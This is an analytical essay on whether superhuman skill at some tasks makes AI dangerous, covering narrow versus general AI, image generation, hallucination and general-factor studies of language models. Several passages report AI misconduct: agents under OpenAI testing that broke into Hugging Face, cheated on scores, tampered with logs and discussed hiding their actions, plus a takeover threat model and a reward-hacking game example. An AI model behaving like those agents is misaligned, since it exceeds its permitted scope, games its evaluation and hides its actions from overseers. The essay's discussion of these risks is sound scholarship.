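# Does superhuman skill at some tasks make an AI system dangerous? What "smart" has to mean in the argument

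## The argument from superhuman skill to danger, and its terms

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems already outperform people at some tasks. A chess engine can defeat any grandmaster, an image generator produces a picture in seconds, and the language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT can answer questions on more subjects than any scholar has studied. Some people conclude that such systems are smart, or soon will be, and that smart machines are dangerous. Others reply that a pocket calculator is also superhuman at arithmetic but isn't dangerous.

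Step by step, the argument runs:

1. AI is already superhuman at some tasks.
2. Whatever is superhuman at some tasks is smart, or soon will be.
3. Whatever is smarter than people is unusually dangerous.

Therefore AI is, or soon will be, unusually dangerous.

Premise 1 is true, as long as "superhuman" has a fixed meaning. Superhuman performance means doing a stated task better than the best people do it, on a stated measure such as quality, speed, cost or breadth. Shannon Vallor (2024), in *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, objects to the word because she thinks calling AI "superhuman" erases what is most important about being human. But calling a machine superhuman at a stated task, on a stated measure, implies nothing about what is most important about being human. For example, a machine can be superhuman at long division without resembling a mathematician in any other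 way.

### What the calculator shows

The plain argument fails at premise 2, the step from skill to smartness. A smart watch adds and subtracts billions of times faster than any person, as Scientific American's *What the History of Math Can Teach Us* points out, but arithmetic is only one of the many techniques that make up human intelligence. The Netherlands eScience Center (2019) calls "superhuman" little more than an over-used buzzword and notes that people have exploited the superhuman powers of oxen and dogs for thousands of years. Kevin Kelly, on his site The Technium, calls the calculator "a genius in math" and adds the squirrel, which can remember where it left several thousand acorns. If premise 2 were right, the watch and the squirrel would be smart or becoming smart, yet pocket calculators have existed for about half a century without becoming smart.

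A chess engine is a better counterexample than a calculator, which is arguably not AI at all. *What is AI superintelligence?* (Flora Salim, 2024) follows a scheme by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google that classifies the calculator as "no AI" because it only carries out rules that a programmer wrote. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, does count as AI in that scheme. Chess programs have become far stronger since then without gaining skill at any other task.

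The underlying fault is that "smart" changes its meaning partway through the argument, and no single meaning makes both premise 2 and premise 3 true of the chess engine Deep Blue. If "smart" means "very good at something", premise 2 is true of Deep Blue but premise 3 is false, since being very good at chess endangers no one. If it means "good at most things that take thought", premise 3 becomes worth arguing about, but Deep Blue is an exception to premise 2.

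However, the calculator reply proves less than people who use it tend to think. One counterexample refutes a claim about everything that is superhuman at some task, but it doesn't show whether a particular system with a much wider range of skills than a calculator is smart or dangerous.

A narrow system performs well only on one task or a small family of tasks. Deep Blue is one, and so is AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins at a superhuman level. General intelligence is roughly the ability to succeed at a wide range of tasks, including unfamiliar ones, though definitions differ in ways that matter later. In *Do we already have AGI?* (artificial general intelligence), Benjamin Todd separates how many tasks a system can do from how well it does each of them. In these terms, Deep Blue was narrow and strong, while GPT-2, an early language model, was perhaps general and weak.

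Current chatbots fit neither description neatly. Their abilities are jagged, far above human level in some areas and below it in others. Todd, writing when GPT-5.4 was current, rated them superhuman at reading and recalling text, but worse than almost all people at managing a project of more than a couple of days or dealing with someone who is trying to scam them. Such ratings go out of date within months. The jaggedness does not surprise people who worry about AI. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that expects disaster from the technology, predicts in *The Problem* (2024) that weak AIs will show "a strange mix of subhuman and superhuman skills".

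Nick Bostrom (1997), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, defined superintelligence, the far end of the scale, as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains" at nearly everything, from creative work in science to wisdom and dealing with other people. He excluded companies and the scientific community, which can do things no individual could, because they are not intellects and are worse than a single brain at many things. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with "the scientific community". His 2014 book *Superintelligence*, in the wording given by the *Superintelligence Reading Group*, applies the term to every intellect that far outdoes human thinking "in virtually all domains of interest". Yorick Wilks (2019), a critic of Bostrom, explained that the definition has to mention many domains because computers have long outperformed people in narrow ones, from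 arithmetic to chess. The standard definition of what people fear therefore excludes machines that are superhuman only at narrow tasks, such as calculators.

### Who makes the argument

Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped lay the groundwork for modern AI, has come closest to the plain version of the argument. The day after news broke of his resignation from Google, he told the BBC that GPT-4 "eclipses a person in the amount of general knowledge it has" (Taylor, 2023, *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ warns of ‘nightmare scenario’*). Its reasoning was not as good, but given the rate of progress he expected that to improve quite fast, "so we need to worry about that". MIT Sloan reported that he put the margin in knowledge at a thousandfold, and RNZ (2024), the New Zealand broadcaster, reported that he put it at thousands of times. These figures are loose, but no one doubts that such systems have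 more general knowledge than a person.

Hinton adds a trend to the plain argument, and he also links recall to thought. RNZ reports him saying that no sharp line separates holding general knowledge from being able to reason. If he is right, superhuman recall is already a partial sign of intelligence, but if he is wrong, GPT-4's knowledge is closer to the squirrel's acorns. By November 2026 his emphasis had changed again. The Bulgarian daily 24 Chasa, in *Кръстникът на съвременния AI*, reports him telling European leaders in Dublin that the main problem is that being intelligent and sharing human goals are quite different things.

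In the same month, Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* quoted Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, as saying "Superintelligence is arriving." Wang's reasons concerned what forthcoming models might do, above all that they could automate AI research and so improve themselves. The outlet took him to be reacting to a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, who believed he had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem, with the help of the company's chatbot Claude. A single unverified proof would be weak support for Wang's announcement.

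The best-known pessimists, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, do not use the plain argument. *Isn't ChatGPT already a general intelligence?* (2025), on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, answers that it could be yes or no, depending on what one means. They guess that GPT-5, the newest model when they wrote, was still less general at reasoning than a human child, though it could recite from more textbooks. They say that ChatGPT feels "generally dumber in some deep sense than a human". Their case for danger is about later systems and, they write, does not depend on whether ChatGPT is "really" a general intelligence. They argue that AI will probably acquire whatever lets humans, and not chimpanzees, build rockets and cities, that it will at some point surpass people, and that powerful AIs will probably have their own goals and pursue them stubbornly.

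MIRI, where both men work, argues similarly that AI progress has no ceiling at human level, that a superintelligence would very likely pursue goals, that those goals would very likely be the wrong ones, and that the result would be lethal. It cites superhuman skill at particular games only as evidence for the first claim. Katja Grace's *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) sets out the usual argument for existential risk in order to criticize it, and likewise starts that argument from the claim that superhuman systems are likely to be goal-directed.

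Some of the confusion comes from the word "superhuman". Grace uses "superhuman AI" to mean a system somewhat more capable than the most capable human, while Yudkowsky and Soares mean one that is clearly better overall than the smartest individuals at solving problems and working out what is true. A reader can easily confuse this general sense with the narrow one in which AlphaFold is superhuman at protein structures, and then premise 2 seems true by definition.

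Critics have disputed the inference from skill to smartness for years. Dubhashi and Lappin (2017) called the jump from recent successes in machine learning to superintelligence "more than fanciful". They argued that nearly all those successes had come in narrow tasks such as image recognition, and from training on large amounts of labelled data. This was a fair description of the systems of the day, but it fits much less well now that a single language model writes code, translates and answers examination questions. Anyone who wants to reject the inference now needs an argument about systems with broad and uneven skills.

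### What "unusually dangerous" means

Almost every useful technology hurts somebody, so premise 3 is informative only if it compares AI systems with other technologies. "Unusually dangerous" here means worse than ordinary technologies on severity (how bad the harm is for those affected), reach (how many people one failure or attack can harm) and how far people can stop or reverse the harm. Car crashes can cause severe harm, but a single crash affects few people, and the manufacturer can recall a faulty model.

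The one-sentence statement on AI risk that hundreds of prominent people signed in 2023 listed AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, which both reach across borders and are very hard to halt once they are under way. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) argues that a failure in a narrow system may have dire consequences, but that they stay "limited in scope", whereas a generally intelligent system would have no such limit. The case of codebreaking below gives a reason to doubt that narrow systems are so well contained.

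The harm can also come about in different ways:

- Misuse is harm that a person intends and an AI system helps to bring about. Hinton had this in mind in 2023 when he said it was hard to see how to keep "bad actors" from using the technology for bad things.
- An accident is harm that nobody intends, from a fault or a badly specified task, and that operators can end once they notice it. Brookings retells a harmless example. Developers trained a program to collect points in a computer race, expecting it to win, and it learned to go round in circles collecting points and never finished.
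- Loss of control is harm from an AI system that pursues ends its operators did not choose and cannot stop.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, described the extreme case of lost control in his Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), he defines an AI takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursuing goals decide what happens on Earth. Anyone who tried to stop them, including the American president, would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. He thinks many people would probably die. Such a takeover would be extremely severe and far-reaching, and nobody could undo it.

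A real event can have features of both an accident and loss of control. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on computer security broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026), Christiano told his audience that the agents cheated to get a good score and tampered with logs. They were pursuing an end that their operators had not chosen, which points to loss of control, but people could still shut them down, which points to an accident. Christiano and Wiblin say the episode unfolded almost as a takeover attempt would, except that the agents did not treat humans as obstacles to overcome and had no ambition to take over completely.

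### Three stronger versions

The trend version of the argument replaces "some tasks" with a growing list of tasks. Infobae reports that Christiano's evidence includes a Center for AI Safety test made up of jobs that clients had given to freelancers, each taking about ten hours. AI systems did around 40% of these acceptably by November 2026, up from under 2% a year earlier. He also said that AI had advanced mathematics more in October 2026 than the previous decade had. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports his extrapolation that, if progress since 2018 is any guide, in four years the world could have billions of AI systems that outperform the best humans at everything.

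Brookings warned in July 2025 that exponential growth cannot continue forever in a finite system, and said that progress had slowed. Christiano agrees that growth has limits, but he sees no evidence that they will take effect within four years, and the freelance figures are hard to reconcile with a lasting slowdown. His forecasts of disaster are much less firm than these measurements. Infobae reports that in September he put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within one year and 15% within three, and called the numbers personal judgements.

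The trend version still depends on a form of premise 2, that enough separate skills add up to general intelligence. Those skills also have to belong to one system, because a list that takes arithmetic from the calculator, chess from Deep Blue and proteins from AlphaFold can keep growing without any one system becoming smart. MIRI's favourite example has this weakness. Within a year, programs for the board game Go went from never winning a match against the weakest human professionals to never losing one against the best. That is good evidence that machines do not stay at human level for long on a given task, but it is no evidence about the next task. The freelance jobs are stronger evidence, because they are varied and general-purpose models do them. Even if one system does become broadly skilled, the argument still needs premise 3, that a system smarter than people is dangerous for that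 reason.

The dangerous-skill version drops premise 2. Some tasks are dangerous in themselves, and a machine that is superhuman at one of them is a hazard whether or not it is smart. Breaking into computers is the current example. In *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI*, written for the campaign group ControlAI, Bilge (2026) notes that OpenAI admitted in August 2026 that it could no longer rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in one of its models. "Critical" is the most dangerous rating in OpenAI's own safety framework. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra as its first model at that level.

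A calculator could be dangerous if it could break codes. RSA, a widely used encryption method, is secure only because nobody knows a fast way to split a very large number into its prime factors. A calculator that could do this piece of arithmetic would be no smarter than any other calculator, but it would expose private messages and bank traffic around the world, including traffic that eavesdroppers had recorded years before. Early in December 2026 the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *AI #197* that US security agencies and eight large technology firms had issued statements about recent advances in cryptography, and that the firms and the government were urging a rapid move to codes that quantum computers cannot break. He put off a full account until the situation was clearer, so it is too early to credit AI with the advances.

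This version holds only if one skill, without general intelligence, is enough to cause severe and widespread harm. The harm usually also requires a person who wants to cause it, so this is mainly an argument about misuse.

In the agency version of the argument, the danger depends on whether the system with the skills also has agency, meaning that it acts on the world in pursuit of a goal over many steps without a person choosing each one. A chess engine proposes a move and waits. The agents that attacked Hugging Face chained one skill to the next on their own. According to 24 Chasa's account of Christiano's lecture, they gained administrator rights, set up their own communication channel and discussed how to hide what they did. Todd thinks agency comes with breadth of ability. On this view, AI with abilities narrower than a human's will remain a tool, while AI that could do almost everything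 a person can might act independently, more like an addition to the workforce or even a new species.

This version depends on two claims that do not follow from superhuman skill. The systems have to pursue goals that people did not choose, and they have to be capable enough that people cannot stop them, so the argument still needs premise 3. Brookings disputes the first claim, arguing that AI models, even superintelligent ones, are tools that do nothing unless humans tell them to. But it concedes that things could go seriously wrong when developers specify the task badly, which undermines most of its objection. OpenAI's agents attacked a company unconnected to the test that people had set them. Salim doubts the second claim. She argues that people can keep a high level of control over a highly automated system, so autonomy alone does not mean that nobody can switch a system off.

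## What image generation and knowledge recall show about a system

People who say that AI is already superhuman usually mean that it makes pictures faster than any artist or recalls more facts than any scholar. Both claims are true, but speed is only one measure of skill at making pictures. Others are cost, realism and artistic quality, and a generator that beats people on one measure can lose on another.

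### Speed and cost

Image generators are obviously faster than people, even without a formal test, because they can make a picture in seconds that would take an illustrator hours. West and colleagues (2023), in *The Generative AI Paradox*, didn't collect human pictures to compare with a generator's because they thought it impractical to ask people for such detailed images.

AI images seem to cost far less than human-made ones, and some evidence suggests they attract clicks about as well. *AI in disguise* (Exner, Hartmann and colleagues, 2025) studied advertisements that ran on Taboola, a US advertising platform, in the summer of 2023. It found 1,186 natural experiments, covering 4,633 ads, in which one advertiser had launched ads with human-made images and ads with AI images on the same day in the same campaign. People clicked on the AI images 0.76% of the time and on the human-made ones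 0.65% of the time, but there was no significant difference within each experiment. The paper cites earlier work that puts the cost of AI images orders of magnitude lower. The images came from Stable Diffusion 2, which was already an old generator.

Later studies disagree about whether AI ads outperform human ones. The Decoder's *Telling consumers an ad is AI generated cuts clicks by 31 percent* describes a field study on Google's ad network in which ads made entirely by AI got 19% more clicks than the human control. INFORMS's *AI-Generated Ads Dramatically Outperform Human Designers in Live Campaign* (2026) reports that a purpose-built AI system beat human designers. But *Research* (Peruta, 2026), a Harvard Business Review article on a study of 3,000 US consumers, reports that AI ads did worse even when people couldn't tell them from human ones. None of these results would establish superhuman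 quality, because the designers of ordinary banner ads are not the best designers.

### Realism

To test realism, researchers show people AI images mixed with photographs and ask which are which. A generator that fooled everyone on this test would have matched a camera. That wouldn't show that the generator is smart, because a camera produces realistic images without being smart.

The results depend heavily on the generator and on who chose the pictures. In *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits*, Kim and Kim (2026) had 1,664 adults judge 20 portraits each, some real and some made in July 2025 by ChatGPT-4o and Google's Imagen 3. They were right 85.2% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. But in Pavão's *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (2025), 165 people were right only 54% of the time on Midjourney images he had carefully selected. People do worse on other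 kinds of pictures than they did on Kim and Kim's portraits. In *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* (2025), people were right on 69% of everyday scenes and 60% of a set of special scenes, where they caught only 40% of the AI images. Video can be harder still. In *DF26* (2026), people caught 25% of the clips from the most deceptive generator but also took 24% of genuine clips for fakes, so they had practically no ability to tell the two apart.

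Newer generators are not always more convincing. In *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5*, Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) tested 524 people on fake faces from five generators. Before any training, people looking at one image at a time were right about 57% of the time when the fakes came from StyleGAN2, released in 2020, and 75% to 82% of the time when they came from GPT-5. Guo and colleagues think the polished, idealized look of the newer images makes them easier to spot. The oldest system in the test was therefore the most convincing, and it was also one of the narrowest, since the face version of StyleGAN2 can draw only faces. Its result may be partly due to the real photographs in the test, which came from the same collection that its makers had used to train it. Still, a system doesn't need broad abilities to make a realistic face.

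### Artistic quality

The definition of superhuman performance requires a comparison with the best people, and Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) attempt one in *DesignTaste*. They wrote 403 briefs based on award-winning designs, each giving the subject and purpose but leaving the appearance open. Six commercial image models each produced a design for every brief. An AI judge scored these designs and the winning works on five dimensions, without knowing which was which. Only one model, ArtArk, had a higher average overall score than the award winners, and all six scored lower than the winners on originality.

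ArtArk's win deserves some suspicion because the researchers host their code under an account with ArtArk's name and a single AI judge gave all the scores. Rondini, Alvarez-Martin and colleagues (2025), in *Stable diffusion models reveal a persisting human–AI gap in visual creativity*, found that AI and human judges can disagree a lot. They asked 27 visual artists and 26 non-artists to imagine pictures based on abstract shapes and each draw one. A Stable Diffusion model did the same task, sometimes with a person's idea in its prompt. The 255 people who rated the drawings, without knowing where they came from, put the artists first and the unaided AI last. With a human idea in the prompt, the AI came close to the non-artists. GPT-4o gave the same drawings higher marks all round, and in its ratings the AI drawings as a group were no longer significantly worse than the human ones.

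Ordinary viewers judge AI art less harshly than this might suggest. In *The Lovelace Test of Intelligence* (2025), people gave AI paintings an average of 3.3 out of 5 and human paintings 3.2, though the test used only four images. In *Judging AI-generated paintings*, viewers could tell AI paintings from human ones better than chance and still preferred the AI ones. So AI can please the public about as well as a competent painter, but nobody has shown that it makes better art than the best artists. Image generation supports premise 1 on speed and cost, but not yet on artistic quality.

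### From prompt to picture

Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model trained on a huge collection of captioned pictures. In training, software adds random noise to a picture, and the model tries to predict that noise from the noisy picture and its caption. This repeats with different pictures and amounts of noise until the model's predictions are good.

To make a new picture, the model starts from a grid of pure noise. It predicts which part of the grid is noise, removes a little of it, and repeats until a coherent image appears. The prompt, turned into a list of numbers, steers every step towards features that match the words.

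To generate good images, a model has to do more than store old photographs. It has to capture how fur looks in evening light, which way shadows fall, and which shapes tend to go with the word "violin". But the procedure doesn't require it to count or to work out what the objects in the picture are for. For example, watches in advertisements nearly always show about ten past ten. A model could learn from these pictures to draw a convincing watch without learning how the hands tell the time, and it might then draw ten past ten when someone asks for twenty to four.

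Many newer systems both draw pictures and answer questions about them. According to *What Generation Knows* (2026), such systems often use separate internal representations for the two jobs, because describing a picture depends mostly on its meaning, while drawing one requires fine visual details that a description can omit, such as the position of each whisker on a cat.

### Making without understanding, and the reverse

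A person who can paint a convincing horse can also recognize a horse and answer questions about it. West and colleagues proposed that this link is much weaker in AI models. Write g for how well someone produces outputs on a task t, and u for how well they understand such outputs. The hypothesis is that

if g(human, t) = g(model, t), then u(human, t) − u(model, t) > ε,

where ε is some reasonably large margin. In words, if a person and a model are equally good at making something, the person will understand it a good deal better.

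West and colleagues tested models' understanding by asking them to pick the correct output from several candidates and to answer questions about outputs a model had produced. On 10 of 13 language datasets, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 or both were better than people at producing answers but worse at picking the right one. In the vision tests, OpenCLIP had to pick the image that matched a description. It was right every time when the wrong options were obviously wrong, but only about 69% of the time when they were similar to the right one. People did well in both cases.

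The vision half of the study was weak evidence for the hypothesis. Midjourney drew the pictures and other programs answered questions about them, so the result didn't show a gap between the two skills in any one system. The study also assumed, without measuring it, that people draw worse than Midjourney.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Gap between Understanding and Generation within Unified Multimodal Models*, avoided the first problem by testing systems that do both jobs. They wrote 646 questions that a system can answer either in words or with a picture. For example, it might have to name the author of *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, or else produce a portrait of him. The percentages of correct answers for the two commercial systems were:

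| Type of question | GPT-Image-1, in words | GPT-Image-1, as a picture | Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, in words | Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, as a picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World knowledge | 95.9 | 68.0 | 94.6 | 62.6 |
| Following instructions | 95.7 | 90.4 | 73.4 | 77.7 |
| Reasoning | 73.0 | 56.1 | 61.3 | 30.5 |
| Counting | 25.0 | 10.0 | 19.0 | 1.0 |

The gap is now mostly the opposite of the one West and colleagues predicted. These systems can usually describe more in words than they can draw. When Wang and colleagues trained a new fact into one side of a system, the other side often didn't learn it.

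*GIR-Bench* (2025) suggests this happens because such systems reason mainly in their language part, which has only a thin connection to the part that draws. *Does Understanding Inform Generation in Unified Multimodal Models?* (2025) tested for this by teaching the understanding side a new fact and then asking for a picture that depended on it. This test distinguishes a system that lacks the fact from one that has it but can't use it when drawing, and it again showed a significant gap.

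The slogan from 2023 that AI can create what it doesn't understand is only half right, because AI can also understand things it can't create. The quality of a picture is therefore poor evidence of whether the system understands what it drew.

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) scored GPT-5 on a ten-part test, and the visual part showed the split that West and colleagues described. GPT-5 got 2 of the 3 points for generating images and short videos, but 0 of 2 for visual reasoning, which includes mentally rotating shapes and working out which flat pattern folds into a given cube. It also got 2 of 4 for perception and nothing for spatial scanning, such as finding the way through a maze.

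GPT-5 also did poorly on Wang and colleagues' counting task. A picture might show three ducks and two birds, and the system has to swap the numbers and answer "two ducks and three birds". Children can do this, but GPT-5 answered correctly in words only 24% of the time.

These scores belong to models from 2025, and at least one kind of perception has improved quickly since. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits*, gave 19 models almost the same set of portraits that Kim and Kim had shown to people. The models saw one portrait at a time and had to say whether it was real or AI-generated. In June 2026 the best models only matched adults in their twenties and thirties. Four weeks later OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.8%, against 88.5% for people in their twenties. This result counts against the claim that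 AI can make pictures but not judge them.

The new models judged differently from people, though. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 caught every fake but also called 23% of the real photographs fake, whereas people made both kinds of mistake about equally often. The average model also changed its answer on about a quarter of the images when it was given a different set of labelled examples at the start. Random variation between runs explains only part of those changes.

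### Recall

A claim about recall can refer to how many subjects a system covers, how often its answers are right, or whether it declines to answer when it lacks the fact. Current models are much better at covering many subjects than at declining to answer when they lack the fact.

Models look most superhuman in the breadth of their knowledge. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 9 points out of 10 for general knowledge, on questions limited to what a well-educated adult could be expected to know. Models also answer specialist questions in law, chemistry and medieval history, and no scholar covers all three. But GPT-5 got 0 points out of 4 for avoiding hallucinations, which are invented answers that a model presents as fact. One test question is about Napoleon's key strategy in his South African campaign. Napoleon never campaigned there, and the right answer is to point that out.

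AA-Omniscience, a test by the company Artificial Analysis, measures knowledge recall with questions from many technical fields. According to *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*, a right answer earns points, a wrong one loses points and a refusal counts as zero, on a scale from −100 to 100. When GPT-5.2 led the company's overall ranking, only five models scored above zero, so the rest would have done at least as well by refusing every question. Gemini 3 Pro Preview came first with a score of 13, answering 54% of the questions correctly with a hallucination rate of 88%. Claude Opus 4.5 came second with a score of 10, answering 43% correctly with a hallucination rate of 58%.

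The article defines the hallucination rate as wrong answers divided by all answers. That can't be correct, because Gemini's 54% accuracy and 88% hallucination rate add up to more than 100%. The numbers fit if the rate is the share of questions a model answered wrongly instead of declining, out of those it didn't get right. Gemini didn't get 46% of the questions right, and 88% of 46 is about 40.5. Subtracting that from 54 gives 13.5, close to its reported score. The same calculation for Claude, with 43% correct and 33% wrong, gives 10. On this reading, Gemini declined about one question in eighteen and Claude about one in four.

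Newer models have replaced both, but the example shows that a system can know many facts and still be unreliable. A scholar who answered only 5% of the questions, all correctly, and said "I don't know" to the rest would score 5. That is less than Gemini or Claude but more than Grok 4, which scored 1 and came third. The models can produce far more facts than the scholar, but the scholar's answers are more reliable than those of most models, so which of them is better at recall depends on what the word means.

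People are also far from perfect at judging their own knowledge. In the portrait study by Kim and colleagues, people who felt more confident were more often right, but the correlation was only moderate (0.38). The models' confidence ratings were mostly uninformative, although the July models did better.

An encyclopedia also contains more facts than any scholar can remember, and nobody calls it smart. A reader who looks up Napoleon's South African campaign will find no entry, which is evidence that it never happened. A search engine covers far more material and shows where each page comes from, so the reader can check it. A language model working without a search tool has no documents to look up. It builds an answer from the traces that many texts left in its internal numbers during training, and it can do this just as fluently when it has few traces of the subject.

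But a model also does more than an encyclopedia. Hendrycks and colleagues test common sense with questions such as whether making a sandwich takes longer than baking bread. No encyclopedia has an article on that, and a search engine could find the answer only if someone had written it down. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both got full marks for common sense. To answer the sandwich question, a model has to combine facts about sandwiches with facts about bread, which gives some support to Hinton's view that there is no sharp line between holding knowledge and reasoning with it. A model's recall is better evidence of intelligence than the squirrel's acorns are because the model combines facts, and the number of facts it holds adds very little to that evidence.

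### Do critics keep moving the standard?

A believer in the plain argument could object that critics seem to reject any test once a machine has passed it. People treated a good memory, quick arithmetic and skill at chess as signs of intelligence until machines had them. Now that machines draw pictures and answer questions on every subject, critics ask for originality, visual reasoning and a willingness to say "I don't know". Hendrycks and colleagues partly agree with this objection. They call AGI a "constantly moving goalpost", with criteria that change as specialized systems master one task after another.

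Critics reply that people learned something about the task from each success. Before calculating machines, anyone who could multiply long numbers could also hold a conversation and plan a journey, so skill at multiplication was a fair sign of those wider abilities. The calculator showed that multiplication doesn't require them. Deep Blue showed the same for chess, and StyleGAN2 for generating realistic faces. Once a machine can do a task without the wider abilities, it makes sense to stop treating skill at that task as a sign of them in machines, though it can still be one in people. Psychologists still test people's arithmetic and memory, and this doesn't commit them to calling a calculator intelligent.

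Sometimes a machine only appears to have met the standard. Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026) introduces an interview with the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who cites as a warning Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do mathematics in the early 1900s. Hans tapped out correct answers with his hoof, until a psychologist found that he was reacting to small movements his questioners made without noticing. This showed that Hans couldn't do arithmetic even by the original standard. Mitchell thinks researchers still lack good methods for measuring what AI systems can do, and wants to borrow some from the study of babies and animals.

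I think the critics are mostly right about the past, but their reply gets weaker the more often they use it.

If critics respond to success at every task by saying that the task evidently didn't need intelligence, they imply that people don't need intelligence either. This reply also considers each task separately. A calculator can do arithmetic without being able to hold a conversation, but that doesn't show that a single system lacks intelligence when it can do both and also beats young adults at spotting fake photographs.

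The fair way to settle the dispute is to set the test before the machine takes it. Hendrycks and colleagues published their list of ten abilities in October 2025. A critic who accepted that list, then added an eleventh ability once a model had passed all ten, would be unfairly changing the test. Kim and colleagues checked the June and July models for unbalanced judgements under the same rules, so they were not changing the test when they stressed that the July models still had this fault despite overtaking young adults.

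## Whether skill in one domain predicts skill in others

Deep Blue is a counterexample to premise 2 as a universal rule, but a rule with exceptions can still be useful evidence. Height is a good guide to weight, even though not all tall people are heavy. Skill at one task might similarly be a guide to general intelligence, depending on how strongly different skills are correlated. Psychologists have measured these correlations in people for more than a century, and researchers have recently begun to measure them in AI models.

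### The general factor in people

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman reported that people who score well on one mental test tend to score well on others, even when the tests seem to have little in common. For example, someone with a large vocabulary is more likely than average to be good at picturing how a shape looks from behind. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, put the average correlation between two mental tests at about 0.45 to 0.50. A correlation of 0 means one score doesn't help predict the other, and 1 means it predicts the other perfectly.

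If two tests correlate at 0.5, a person in the top 2% on the first will on average score around the top 16% on the second. One score therefore predicts the other, but imprecisely.

Psychologists summarize such correlations with factor analysis and similar methods. Starting from a table of people and their scores on K tests, they look for the single weighted total that captures as much as possible of the differences between people. If every pair of tests correlates at r, this total captures a share of

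(1 + (K − 1)r) / K

of the variance, which is a measure of how much the scores differ. Ten unrelated tests give a share of 10%, and ten tests that correlate at 0.5 give 55%. With real human tests the general factor usually accounts for 40% to 50%.

Psychologists call this factor *g*. Krakauer (2026) notes in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that it predicts job performance, education and health, and that different sets of tests give almost the same *g*, with correlations above 0.95. Researchers have also found general factors in dogs, orangutans and mice.

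Nobody has settled what *g* is. Krakauer distinguishes the statistical pattern from a single thing in the head that might produce it, such as the efficiency of the brain. Godfrey Thomson, an early critic of Spearman, showed that the pattern could arise without a single cause. If each test draws on many small abilities, any two tests will correlate because they draw on some of the same ones. A later theory is that the pattern arises because skills help each other grow during childhood. For instance, reading builds vocabulary, and a larger vocabulary makes reading easier.

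All these explanations rely on facts about people. Human brains share one basic design, and nearly every child learns to talk, recognize faces and remember where things are. But an engineer can build a machine that does only long division. If a researcher gave tests of arithmetic, chess and translation to a calculator, a chess engine and a translation program, each would pass one test and fail the other two, so the correlations between scores would be negative. So the human pattern can't support premise 2 without evidence that it also holds for AI systems.

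### The general factor in language models

Ilić and Gignac treated language models as test-takers to check whether skill in one domain predicts skill in others. In the final version of their study, published in 2024, they started with 3,862 models listed on Hugging Face and cut the list to 591 because many were near-copies. They compared these models on 12 tests of common sense, reading, mathematics and specialist knowledge such as law and medicine. All 66 pairs of tests correlated positively, at 0.73 on average, and a general factor accounted for 66% of the variance. One test score therefore predicts a language model's other scores better than it predicts a person's.

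The tests explain part of the difference. They were long, with a median of 300 questions, and models don't get tired or nervous, so luck affects their scores less. They also used only text, whereas human test batteries usually include shapes and diagrams. But the correlation was still 0.63 among the six shortest tests, and people's scores on purely verbal tests correlate at only 0.55 to 0.60.

Ilić and Gignac left open whether their factor reflects general intelligence or only general achievement. A model may do well because its training covered similar material, and its scores would then be more like a well-prepared student's marks than a sign that it can handle something new.

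Newer models show a strong general factor too. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models on ten benchmarks, the standard tests that AI developers report. A single factor accounted for 75% of the variance in their scores. The researchers saw this partly as a flaw in the benchmarks, many of which seem to measure the same thing.

In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the research group Epoch AI used a more varied set of benchmarks, including video and computer games, and the first factor captured a smaller share of the variance, about half. A second, much weaker factor separated models good at operating a computer from models good at vision and advanced mathematics. The five models that scored highest on this factor were all versions of Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI. Epoch AI's explanation is that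 Anthropic had focused on models that can do coding work by themselves, and that this didn't make them exceptional at advanced mathematics.

Researchers disagree about how many underlying factors explain language models' performance across tasks. According to the *ADELE technical blog*, an early study, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), found three: reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. The blog attributes the disagreement to changes in the models tested and to benchmarks that cover too few kinds of task.

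### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI has built an index on the general factor. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gives each model a single number, C, for its general capability. Each benchmark has a difficulty, D, on the same scale, and a steepness, a. The model's expected score on the benchmark is

1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))).

This is an S-shaped curve that passes through 50% where C equals D. On an invented benchmark with D = 150 and a = 0.1, a model with C = 130 would score about 12%, one with C = 150 would score 50%, and one with C = 162 would score about 77%.

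A computer estimates these numbers by adjusting all of them together until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones. If some models took both an old benchmark and a new one, their scores show how much harder the new one is, so the index can compare models that have no benchmark in common.

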